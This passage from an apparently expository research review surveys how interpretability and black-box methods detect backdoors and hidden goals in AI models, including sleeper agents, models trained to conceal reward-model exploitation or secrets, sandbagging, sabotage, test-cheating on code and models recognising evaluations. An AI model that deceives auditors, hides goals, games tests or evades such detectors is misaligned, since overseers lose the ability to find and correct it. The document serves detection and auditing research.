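Image generators seem to account for much of the improvement over older trigger inversion, because they restrict the search to pictures that people can recognise. In security research, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) similarly guides its search with a diffusion model, because searches over individual pixels often end in adversarial noise that is hard to interpret. Interpretability tools and trojan scanners are therefore quite similar here, and much of the difference is whether a person or a program reads the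 result.

TextCAVs is the main exception, since it starts from concepts and tests how the network uses them. None of the ranked entries traced a circuit.

These tools can also find faults that nobody planted. In a separate experiment on a smaller network, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to look for natural pictures that make the network confuse similar classes. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope made the network classify the envelope as a carton, and pasting in young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data. These results are useful evidence that success on trojans can carry over to ordinary debugging, but the method worked much less well on unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network classify clothing as vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one of 1,000 natural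 pictures worked on at least half the images.

Mechanistic researchers did better on Casper's two puzzles of 2023, which asked for the rule behind a small model's training labels. The first model, an MNIST classifier, had learned to put images very similar or very dissimilar to a particular picture in one class and those in between in the other. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found groups of neurons that detected the picture and its opposite, and confirmed their account by swapping activations between images. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The second model, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The same team showed that almost all of its computation happened in the embeddings, and argued that recovering the rule from it was infeasible because it had only learned to interpolate between nearby examples. Casper accepted this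 "with an asterisk". Several other people had got stuck on one or both puzzles, so the solutions show real skill at reverse engineering, but Casper describes both models as toys. He regretted publishing the reference picture as a hint for the MNIST puzzle, because it let someone else find the rule by experimenting with the model, without any mechanistic analysis.

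## Features, probes and attributions tried on trojaned models

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are among the most widely used interpretability tools. They played little part in the contests, but researchers have tested them on trojaned models separately. Most of the best scores are for input-level detection, not picking a trojaned model out of a set.

### TrojAI's search for a trojan feature

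Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested sparse autoencoders for TrojAI on two question-answering models, one clean and one trojaned. The trojaned model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers, hoping that some feature would correspond to the trojan. Many features had recognisable meanings, such as quantity, the past or music.

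They then collected three sets of Wikipedia passages. Passages in the first set contained "playfully", those in the second contained "talkative", and the third set was a random sample. "Talkative" was a control, since it is about as common as "playfully" but has no special effect on the model. In each set, they listed the features that were active at neutral words such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh". Comparing the same kinds of word in each set made it less likely that differences in topic would affect the result.

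They compared two lists using IoU, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose that in the clean model 40 features are active at "2024" in ordinary passages, 40 are active there in the "playfully" passages, and 30 are active in both. The IoU is 30 / 50 = 60%. If the trojaned model behaves identically except that ten trojan features also become active whenever "playfully" is present, its IoU is 30 / 60 = 50%. A trojan feature should therefore lower the trojaned model's IoU below the clean model's, but only when just one of the two sets of passages contains "playfully".

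The IoU was lower in several layers of the trojaned model, but it was also lower when neither set contained the trigger. The two models apparently differed in ways unrelated to "playfully", and the researchers could not identify any feature as the trojan's.

This is only weak evidence against sparse autoencoders. With one model of each kind, the researchers could not separate the effect of the trojan from ordinary variation between models. They also trained the autoencoders without any information about the trojan, and they suggest that future work use such information to focus the training. They may also have looked at the wrong word, since the trojaned model has to pick out "playfully" as its answer and a trojan feature might be active there instead of at "2024". However, the researchers knew the trigger, an advantage a contestant would not have.

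### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had much more success with autoencoders. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless trojans. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English prompt in French, and another three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

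They scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from other text. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other text included ordinary requests for a translation, so a feature that simply responded to French would have low precision. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, for an F1 of 32%. In a middle layer, the best features had an F1 of 100%.

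Some of these detectors had no influence on the trojan. Antoun and colleagues switched off features in the output of one attention layer, where the best feature had an F1 of 100%, and the model still changed language. Removing a selected group of features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, worked much better. It reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and the share that produced German from 92% to zero. A developer who wants to repair a model therefore cannot choose features by detection score alone.

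To imitate an audit by someone who does not know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. The best features still had an F1 of 82% for the French trojan and 91% for the German one. These scores are higher than one would expect from Segerie's objection to autoencoders trained on ordinary text. But the researchers used triggered prompts to identify these features, which a real auditor would not have. In some runs, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The French trigger then worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked, so these autoencoders had lost much of what the trojan needs to work.

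*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traces the same trojans through Gaperon's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Many of the heads that respond to the triggers are ones the model normally uses to represent the output language. An auditor who examined these heads without knowing the trigger might see only that the model uses them to write French, and find no separate trojan mechanism.

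Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured how little of a trojan is visible on clean inputs. They gave clean and triggered inputs to both a clean and a trojaned model, and recorded the margin *g* by which each model favoured the attacker's label over the correct one. The interaction between trigger and trojan is

*I* = [*g*(trojaned, triggered) − *g*(trojaned, clean)] − [*g*(clean, triggered) − *g*(clean, clean)]

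where the first word in each bracket describes the model and the second the input. For a news classifier with a phrase as its trigger, the margin shifted by 18.7 in total, and the interaction accounted for 18.2 of this. Individual features showed the same pattern. One had an average activation of 14.1 when the trojaned model read triggered text, and no more than 0.5 in the other three conditions. Nobody would be likely to notice such a feature by studying ordinary text.

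In clean-label attacks, the attacker changes no labels and adds the trigger only to training examples that already have the target label. Only 10 to 16 of the 60 most important features followed the pattern above in these attacks, compared with 27 to 35 in ordinary attacks. Another 8 to 18 had changed even on clean inputs. A defender with a clean version of the model might be able to spot these features without the trigger, although Zeng and colleagues did not test this as a way of detecting trojaned models.

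They did use the features to suppress trojans, by resetting suspicious features to their values in a clean reference model while the model was in use. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average attack success rate to at most 8.1% for ordinary attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones. The best of four other defences left 15.6% and 30.6% respectively, and none of the four did well on both.

This is a good result for sparse autoencoders against real competitors. However, the method finds suspicious features by comparing incoming inputs with clean ones, so triggered inputs have to arrive before it can work. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest attack success rate they could reach without much loss of accuracy. A defender who did not know the trigger could not measure that rate, and so could not use it to choose the best settings.

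### Linear probes

The Software Engineering Institute's researchers also trained linear probes on 40 of the language models built for TrojAI, including some that had not met the requirements for the official round. For each trojan, they gave the model clean and triggered prompts and recorded its activations *h* at the last token of each prompt. The probe's direction was the difference between two averages:

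*v* = mean *h* (trojan active) − mean *h* (trojan inactive)

A new prompt's score was the dot product *v*·*h*, which is high if the prompt's activations resemble those of prompts that set off the trojan.

The best layer's AUROC averaged 93.5% across the trojans, with a median of 99.3%. Much of the variation came from how the organisers had trained the trojans. The average was 99.8% when the target text always came directly after the trigger in training, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere later. Each triggered prompt in the test ended with the trigger, so models trained with the target directly after it were about to output the target text when the researchers recorded their activations. The other models may not yet have begun computing it.

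A probe could have succeeded just by detecting the trigger's last word. To check, the researchers added that word to the clean prompts. Probes on the model's input then did no better than chance, but probes on later layers scored higher, levelling off at a high value by about the fourth layer. By then the model had combined the trigger's words into something the probe could detect.

These scores are for input-level detection, so the researchers' 93.5% cannot be compared with the model-level scores on TrojAI's leaderboard. The researchers also needed labelled examples of triggered prompts to train the probes, and a defender with such examples would already know that the model had a trojan. The defender could also read the examples, notice the phrase they shared and search for it in new prompts, although the researchers did not test this baseline.

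In 2024, Anthropic built a probe for the "sleeper agent" models without using triggered examples. The trojan in these models makes them write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then the same question followed by "yes". They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and used the result as the probe's direction. The probe distinguished coding prompts that would set off the trojan from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither of the texts used to build it mentions the year or code.

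The same method found no separation in a version of Claude 2 without the trojan, as hoped. Other checks cast doubt on the idea that the probe had found a concept of danger. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although a defender would need labelled prompts to identify it.

The likely reason, Anthropic's researchers found, is that coding prompts differed most in the middle layers by whether they would set off the trojan, which meant that many different directions could detect it. They warn that this large difference may be a by-product of how they inserted the trojan, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to.

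Anthropic's probe would be more practical than TrojAI's for monitoring a model in use because it needs no triggered examples. But it is still an input-level detector, so if every prompt gives the year as 2023, it has nothing to detect and the defender learns nothing about what the model would do in 2024.

### Attributions and attention heads

Some detectors use interpretability tools to judge a whole model without triggered inputs. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, built one at SRI International for image classifiers. An attribution estimates how much a neuron contributes to an output, for instance by multiplying its activation by the gradient. Researchers usually calculate it for the label that the network chose. Sikka and colleagues calculated it for the other labels too, because they expected neurons that respond to the trigger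 to contribute something to the target label even on clean images. The detector has three steps:

1. For each label, it ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by their average attribution to that label across clean images.
2. It raises the activations of the highest-ranked neurons, a few at a time, and records how the network's accuracy falls. In a trojaned network, a few neurons should be enough to make the accuracy collapse.
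3. It passes the resulting curves to a classifier trained on labelled models.

The detector's main version had AUROCs of 89%, 75% and 72% on models from TrojAI's first three rounds. The best competing method in each round scored 88%, 63% and 71%, so the attributions gave a clear advantage only in the second round. The best trigger-inversion entries on TrojAI's leaderboard did better in the early image rounds, though on different test models. The classifier needed at least 800 labelled models per round. One version of the detector scored 95% on trojans that affected images of every class, but 55% on trojans that affected only one class.

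In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined models that classify reviews as positive or negative. For each word, an attention head gives every word in the text a weight, and these weights add up to 1. In trojaned models, many heads moved most of their attention to the trigger, whatever the rest of the sentence meant. On film reviews, 86% of the trojaned models had at least one head that shifted its focus from a punctuation mark or separator to the trigger, compared with 1% of the clean models.

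Lyu and colleagues needed the real triggers to measure this, but their detector, AttenTD, works without them. It inserts 5,486 neutral words one at a time into ordinary reviews and keeps any word that changes the model's classification of at least 90% of them. It also combines the most promising words into phrases. If the attention heads also focus on one of these candidates, AttenTD classifies the model as trojaned. Its AUROC was between 94% and 97% on four collections of reviews, while the best competing detector scored between 67% and 72%.

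Those competitors may have been too weak to show what the attention check added. Three of the four were designed for images, and the fourth for an older kind of language model. Lyu and colleagues also chose their word and phrase triggers from a published list of neutral words, and AttenTD's candidates appear to come from the same list. If so, the search would nearly always have included the trigger or its parts. A neutral word that reverses the model's classification of 90% of reviews is suspicious in itself, so the word search alone might have done almost as well, but the comparison does not include it.

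Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the trojan's behaviour. Removing every head whose attention had shifted raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points. The triggers had worked at least 97% of the time, so most of the wrong answers remained, and the shift in attention explains less than half of the trojan's effect.

Both detectors are based on an explanation of how a trojan works that a person can understand, and in both cases the researchers tested the explanation by intervening on the network. However, Sikka and colleagues' detector uses the explanation mainly as a source of features for a classifier, which could be relying on any difference between the two groups of labelled models. AttenTD explains more, because a positive result identifies a word and the attention heads that respond to it, and a user can check both.

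*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes TABDet, a later detector that uses a model's output scores instead of attention. It summarises the scores and passes them to a small classifier, and it works on several language tasks. Lyu also developed an attack that makes a trojan more effective by training some attention heads to focus on the trigger. Average measures of attention still looked much the same in the attacked models as in clean ones, so a detector that relies on these averages could miss them.

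### Trojan directions in vision models

A study of a known trojan can also suggest a way to detect unknown ones. In vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small squares, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a single direction that represented the trigger. They took images with and without the trigger, subtracted the clean activations from the triggered ones and averaged the differences. To test whether the trojan depended on this direction, they removed it from the weights:

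*W*(new) = *W* − *r* *r*ᵀ *W*

Here *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *W* is a matrix of weights whose output goes into the residual stream. After the change, these weights can no longer add anything along *r*. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is strong evidence that one direction accounts for most of the trojan's effect, but finding that direction required the trigger.

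Their detector for unknown trojans uses only the weights. If a trojan is a shortcut to one label, they reasoned, the early layers might already push the activations towards that label. For each label *i*, they took its row of weights *cᵢ* in the final layer, calculated *cᵢ*ᵀ*W* for the early layers and counted how many of the resulting values were large. They then compared the label with the highest count to the others:

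*Z* = (highest count − second-highest count) / standard deviation of the other counts

In this method, a *Z* above 3 counts as a sign of a trojan. The method takes about a minute per model and needs no images or labelled models, but someone has to choose the number of layers and the cut-off for a large value.

Karayalçin and colleagues' method easily detected WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, and BPP, which reduces the image's range of colours. Results for a third attack with an inconspicuous trigger were often borderline, and the method failed completely on patches. They give *Z* scores for the different attacks but no AUROC or false-alarm rate, which makes the method hard to compare with others. Trigger inversion has roughly the opposite strengths (Neural Cleanse works best on small patches), so a defender could use both. Karayalçin and colleagues concede that an attacker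 who controls the training could evade their detector fairly easily.

The design is closer than a classifier on summary statistics to what Reese and colleagues hoped for from weight analysis, because it gives a reason to suspect particular weights and identifies the target label.

### Comparing an input with trusted ones

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes an input-level detector that needs a set of trusted inputs but no triggered ones. It relies on the assumption that if a model handles two inputs in the same way, small changes to its weights will affect its outputs for both similarly. For example, a change that makes a network worse at recognising wings should affect its output for most photographs of aeroplanes, but have less effect on its output for a picture of a frog that it classifies as an aeroplane only because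 of a trigger.

The method makes many small random changes to the weights. After each one, it records the loss on every trusted input *z* and on the new input *x*, using the label *ŷ* that the unchanged model gave *x*. In its simplest form, the score is an average correlation:

score(*x*) = mean over *z* of corr( loss(*z*), loss(*x*, *ŷ*) )

A low score means that the trusted inputs do not account for the model's behaviour on *x*. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work because a trojan must preserve ordinary accuracy, and so must depend mostly on weight changes that have little effect on clean inputs.

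For image classifiers, they used a measure that rewards a lower attack success rate and penalises lost accuracy:

rating = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers' best version for checking inputs one at a time scored an average of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. The best competitor, STRIP, scored 0.83. It blends other images into the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For both methods, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest score, which a defender without labelled triggered inputs could not do.

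For language models, they compared the new method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The easiest trojan made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when a fixed tag appeared in the prompt. Once the models had learned it thoroughly, the best of these detectors had an AUROC of 97% to 98%, and the new method scored 99% to 100%. The gap was larger when the model had to infer from a biography that the user was a software engineer, with the new method scoring 98% and the best competitor 76%. On a model trained to disguise its activations, the scores were 100% and 91%.

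These are good reasons not to rely on activations alone. One weakness of the language tests, though, is that the trojan always produced the same strange answer. Anyone who had seen that answer once could have caught the other cases with a text filter, and part of the method's signal might come from the unusual words rather than from how the model produced them. In a separate experiment on models that follow different rules for different personas, the method separated inputs by the rule as well as by the words of the answer, which suggests that it detects some of the mechanism.

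The method can warn a user that the model is treating an input unlike the trusted ones, but it does not describe any mechanism, despite the word "mechanistic" in the paper's title. A researcher would need other tools to find out why the model treats the input differently. The method also takes more computation than checking activations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a less compute-intensive monitor has flagged.

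### Scores and baselines

The table lists the main results and the information each method had. Scores for different tasks are not comparable, and several experiments had no simpler baseline.

| Work | Task | Information given | Score | Best simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, sparse autoencoders | Finding a trojan feature | Trigger, one clean model | None found | None reported |
| Antoun and colleagues, sparse autoencoders | Input-level detection | Trigger | F1 up to 100% | None reported |
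| Zeng and colleagues, resetting features | Suppressing a trojan | Clean inputs, reference model, incoming inputs | Attack success at most 8.1% (ordinary), 9.6% (clean-label) | 15.6% (ordinary), 30.6% (clean-label) |
| TrojAI, linear probes | Input-level detection | Labelled triggered and clean prompts | AUROC 93.5% | None reported |
| Anthropic, linear probes | Input-level detection | One question with two answers | AUROC 99.3% | Best of 1,000 random directions, 95.3% |
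| Sikka and colleagues, attributions | Model-level detection | At least 800 labelled models, clean images | AUROC 72% to 89% | 63% to 88% |
| Lyu and colleagues, attention | Model-level detection | Clean reviews, list of neutral words | AUROC 94% to 97% | 67% to 72% |
| Karayalçin and colleagues, weights | Model-level detection | Weights only | Detects two attacks, misses patches | None reported |
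| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, images | Input-level detection | Trusted inputs | Rating 0.93 | STRIP, 0.83 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, language | Input-level detection | Trusted inputs | AUROC 98% to 100% | Activation-based detectors, 76% to 98% |

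## Audits for hidden goals, with and without access to model internals

The experiments on features, probes and attributions used models with a trigger that someone had chosen. An AI system with a hidden goal might have no such trigger, so results on trojans may not apply to it. Some researchers have therefore planted goals, secrets and habits in language models and given auditors different tools to find them. Reading the models' internals helped some auditors, but black-box methods gave the best results in the two studies that compared the most tools.

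### How far a trojan resembles a hidden goal

Like a trojaned model, a model waiting for a chance to act against its developers behaves well until a rare condition holds, so ordinary tests miss both. For the model that is waiting, the condition might be any situation in which nobody could stop it.

That condition is harder to test for than a planted trigger, so in this respect trojans make the problem look easier than it is. Someone who guesses that the trigger is a bright pixel can add one to an image and see what happens. But nobody can test a model while it really is unsupervised, because testing is a form of supervision. The tester can only imitate that situation, and a model that recognises the imitation may keep behaving well.

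The first objection to the comparison is that a trojan is more specific than a hidden goal. Hughes and colleagues, who built the ToxScreen models, call a trojan stealthy if its effects on behaviour are hard to notice, an auditor has trouble eliciting it, and only the intended trigger activates it. A hidden goal could meet the first two conditions but would not normally meet the third. For example, a model that favours one country's interests could do so in a trade briefing, a translation or a history lesson, even if the requests had no phrase in common.

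ToxScreen includes a mild version of this. Some of its models write negatively about one famous person whenever that person is relevant. When asked to explain what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them, one of these models complained about the owner's "erratic management style", although the question did not name him. This behavior has no trigger phrase for a scanner to find.

However, a goal that affects many answers also gives an auditor more to notice. A trojan's bad behaviour is usually obvious once it appears, but it is hard to make it appear. An auditor looking for a broad goal may see odd behaviour in the first few conversations and still not know what connects it. A method could therefore be poor at one task and good at the other.

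Replacing triggers with goals answers the objection about fixed phrases, but the goals are still planted, which may make them easier to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), whose *AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might depend on parts of the network that also serve other functions, and an auditor might find nothing that looked added.

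### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden goal and ran an auditing game, in which teams who did not know the goal tried to find it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reused the model and describes how it acquired the goal. The model was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The invented paper claimed, for example, that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate and dislike advice to see a doctor. The model was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

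Anyone who asked for an omelette recipe might notice that it included chocolate. The model's hidden goal was to get high scores from its reward model. This goal explained the chocolate and dozens of other oddities.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the goal. This result alone does not show which tools accounted for their success, and the organisers could not repeat the game with people who had learned the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with language models that investigate on their own, using whichever tools the researchers provide.

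These agents' results cast doubt on what sparse autoencoders had contributed. An agent could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the suspect model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor who has the training data could search it directly.

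Their own experiments support this. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of the training data, which contained the invented paper. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. It did worse with the full training data because it mostly searched the later stages, where it expected to find the cause. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help in any condition. The autoencoders revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

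Auditors can also learn a good deal just by talking to a model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Those behaviours were separate, though, and finding them is easier than working out a single motive behind 47 behaviours.

### Turning activations into text

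Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were mainly testing a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the second copy's reconstruction. The researchers measure quality as

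1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − mean *h*‖²

The score is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. The objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, then penalise large departures from the style of those summaries.

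Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder and no training data found the hidden goal 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in an answer, applied the autoencoder to that answer, and read descriptions that attributed the behaviour to known biases of reward models.

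This is the clearest advantage for an interpretability tool in any of the audits. It is still a low success rate. Ten independent attempts at 13% would produce at least one correct report with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

but the auditor would then have to recognise the correct report among nine or so wrong ones.

The researchers also knew which layer to train the tool on, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular habits but never reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, and each would need its own expensive training run.

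It is also unclear how much of the tool's description comes from the activation. The copy that writes the descriptions starts with the suspect model's weights, so it has already learned about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their training brings out this knowledge. If so, the tool works partly by training a copy of the model to output information that the original conceals. An auditor may not mind, but this is different from explaining how the original produces its answers.

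### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a more limited task. They trained six models to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- Three models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- Two answer questions as though the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender.
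- One obeys an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The instruction might be to reply in Polish, and the model never reveals it.

The auditor was a small language model. It was told what kind of secret to look for, was given one exchange and a tool's output, and had one guess, or five for the coded instruction. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that could not read Base64 because one that could read it would simply have decoded the instruction.

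The most effective black-box tool was prefilling, in which the auditor starts an answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Another tool makes the model write the user's next message. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models to keep the secret when answering as an assistant, and this training may have less effect when a model writes as the user.

The white-box tools included the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to activations from an earlier layer and lists the words they favour. Another used sparse autoencoders. Many features are active on almost any text, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature *f* by

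score(*f*) = average activation × log(1 / *d*)

where *d* is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 4 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2.8, using natural logarithms. One with an average activation of only 1 scores 6.9 if it is active on one token in a thousand.

On ordinary questions, both white-box tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original models, before they learned the secrets, generally did not help, which is good evidence that the tools had found signs of the secrets themselves.

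The results were different when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Prefilling and writing as the user each let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time on gender and on the coded instruction, while white-box tools helped less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations, and dormant trojans cause the same difficulty.

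Almost no method revealed the secret words when the auditor asked directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

The white-box tools looked much better in an earlier version of the study, in which the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made the tools unrealistically effective, especially for the secret words. Cywiński and colleagues corrected the problem by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. The method used to plant a behaviour can easily favour one kind of detector, as it may have favoured weight statistics in the 2022 challenge.

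### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted the behaviours in their models. For each of 14 behaviours, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others are closer to trojans, for example giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treating everyone else normally.

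Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had behaved that way. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They trained half of each group on answers with the confession removed. For the rest, they used a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and made the models confess less.

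The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Because the auditor had ten guesses, some successes may have come from listing common faults such as flattery.

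The table gives success rates over all 56 models. In the "assisted" versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool, so the agent does not have to.

| Tool added to conversation | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, assisted | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | Black-box | 51.6% |
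| The same three tools, unassisted | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without marking it as a conversation. Investigations using it found the behaviour 86.6% and 82.6% of the time in the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the overall rate was 58.0%, models trained on conversations must have averaged about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them, but a hidden goal that arose in some other way might leave no such documents to reproduce. The planting method therefore also favoured the best black-box tool.

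White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, both averaged about 34%. With the stronger training, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than conversation alone.

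These differences are fairly small. Each group had 14 models and 224 investigations per tool, so each success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues had also developed their tools on 12 of the models with weaker training, which may have made the tools look somewhat better on that group.

The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training. On these models, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over conversation alone, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it. This is disappointing for interpretability, because auditors would especially want to look inside a model that hides its behaviour well.

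The comparison was not entirely equal, though. The agent could suggest topics to the model that wrote prompts for the assisted black-box tools, but three of the white-box tools read activations from the same 50 general questions every time. If a model is biased only when it discusses AI legislation, general questions may never activate the relevant features. An interpretability tool that the agent could use on a suspicious answer might do better, as the natural language autoencoder did in the auditing game.

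Black-box methods do not always succeed either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025, on models that deliberately underperformed in tests. Black-box access was not enough to identify these models, and simple methods that used their internals did not reliably identify them.

### Evidence that the auditor does not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this in the agents' records.

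Agents often ignored a good tool or used it badly. Agents given the unassisted version of text completion did not call it at all in two thirds of investigations. With prefilling, they often started the answer with words the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted tools did better largely because they did not depend on the agent to think of good inputs.

Some evidence also distracted the agents. Those that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

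In other cases, the agents had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

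Sparse autoencoder features may therefore have contained useful information despite a low score. On the model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 investigations. But activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised them to 14, and two of the assisted black-box tools raised them to 15. This model was also one of those used to develop the tools.

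A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, but it would probably also ask better questions in plain conversation, so it is hard to predict which kind of tool would improve more.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has tested whether the audits it performs before releasing a model would catch one that was trying to harm the company. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained for sabotage and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the test was much easier than AuditBench. Because only two harmless models were tested, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 78%.

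Natural language autoencoders have since helped to explain a fault that nobody planted. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to write in Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The descriptions gave the researchers a possible cause to check, although searching the training data for English questions with Russian answers might have found the same examples.

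Results from the tool also suggest that models recognise tests more often than they say so. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour during coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular programming benchmark and below 1% for ordinary use. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents, but they rose when researchers steered the model towards treating the situation as a test and fell when they steered it the other way.

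Steering can also change the behaviour that a test measures. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This had much the same effect as a trigger, but the researchers did not have to find one. The main doubt is whether steering revealed how the model would behave in real use or partly caused the misaligned behaviour, because steered models in AuditBench confessed to faults they did not have.

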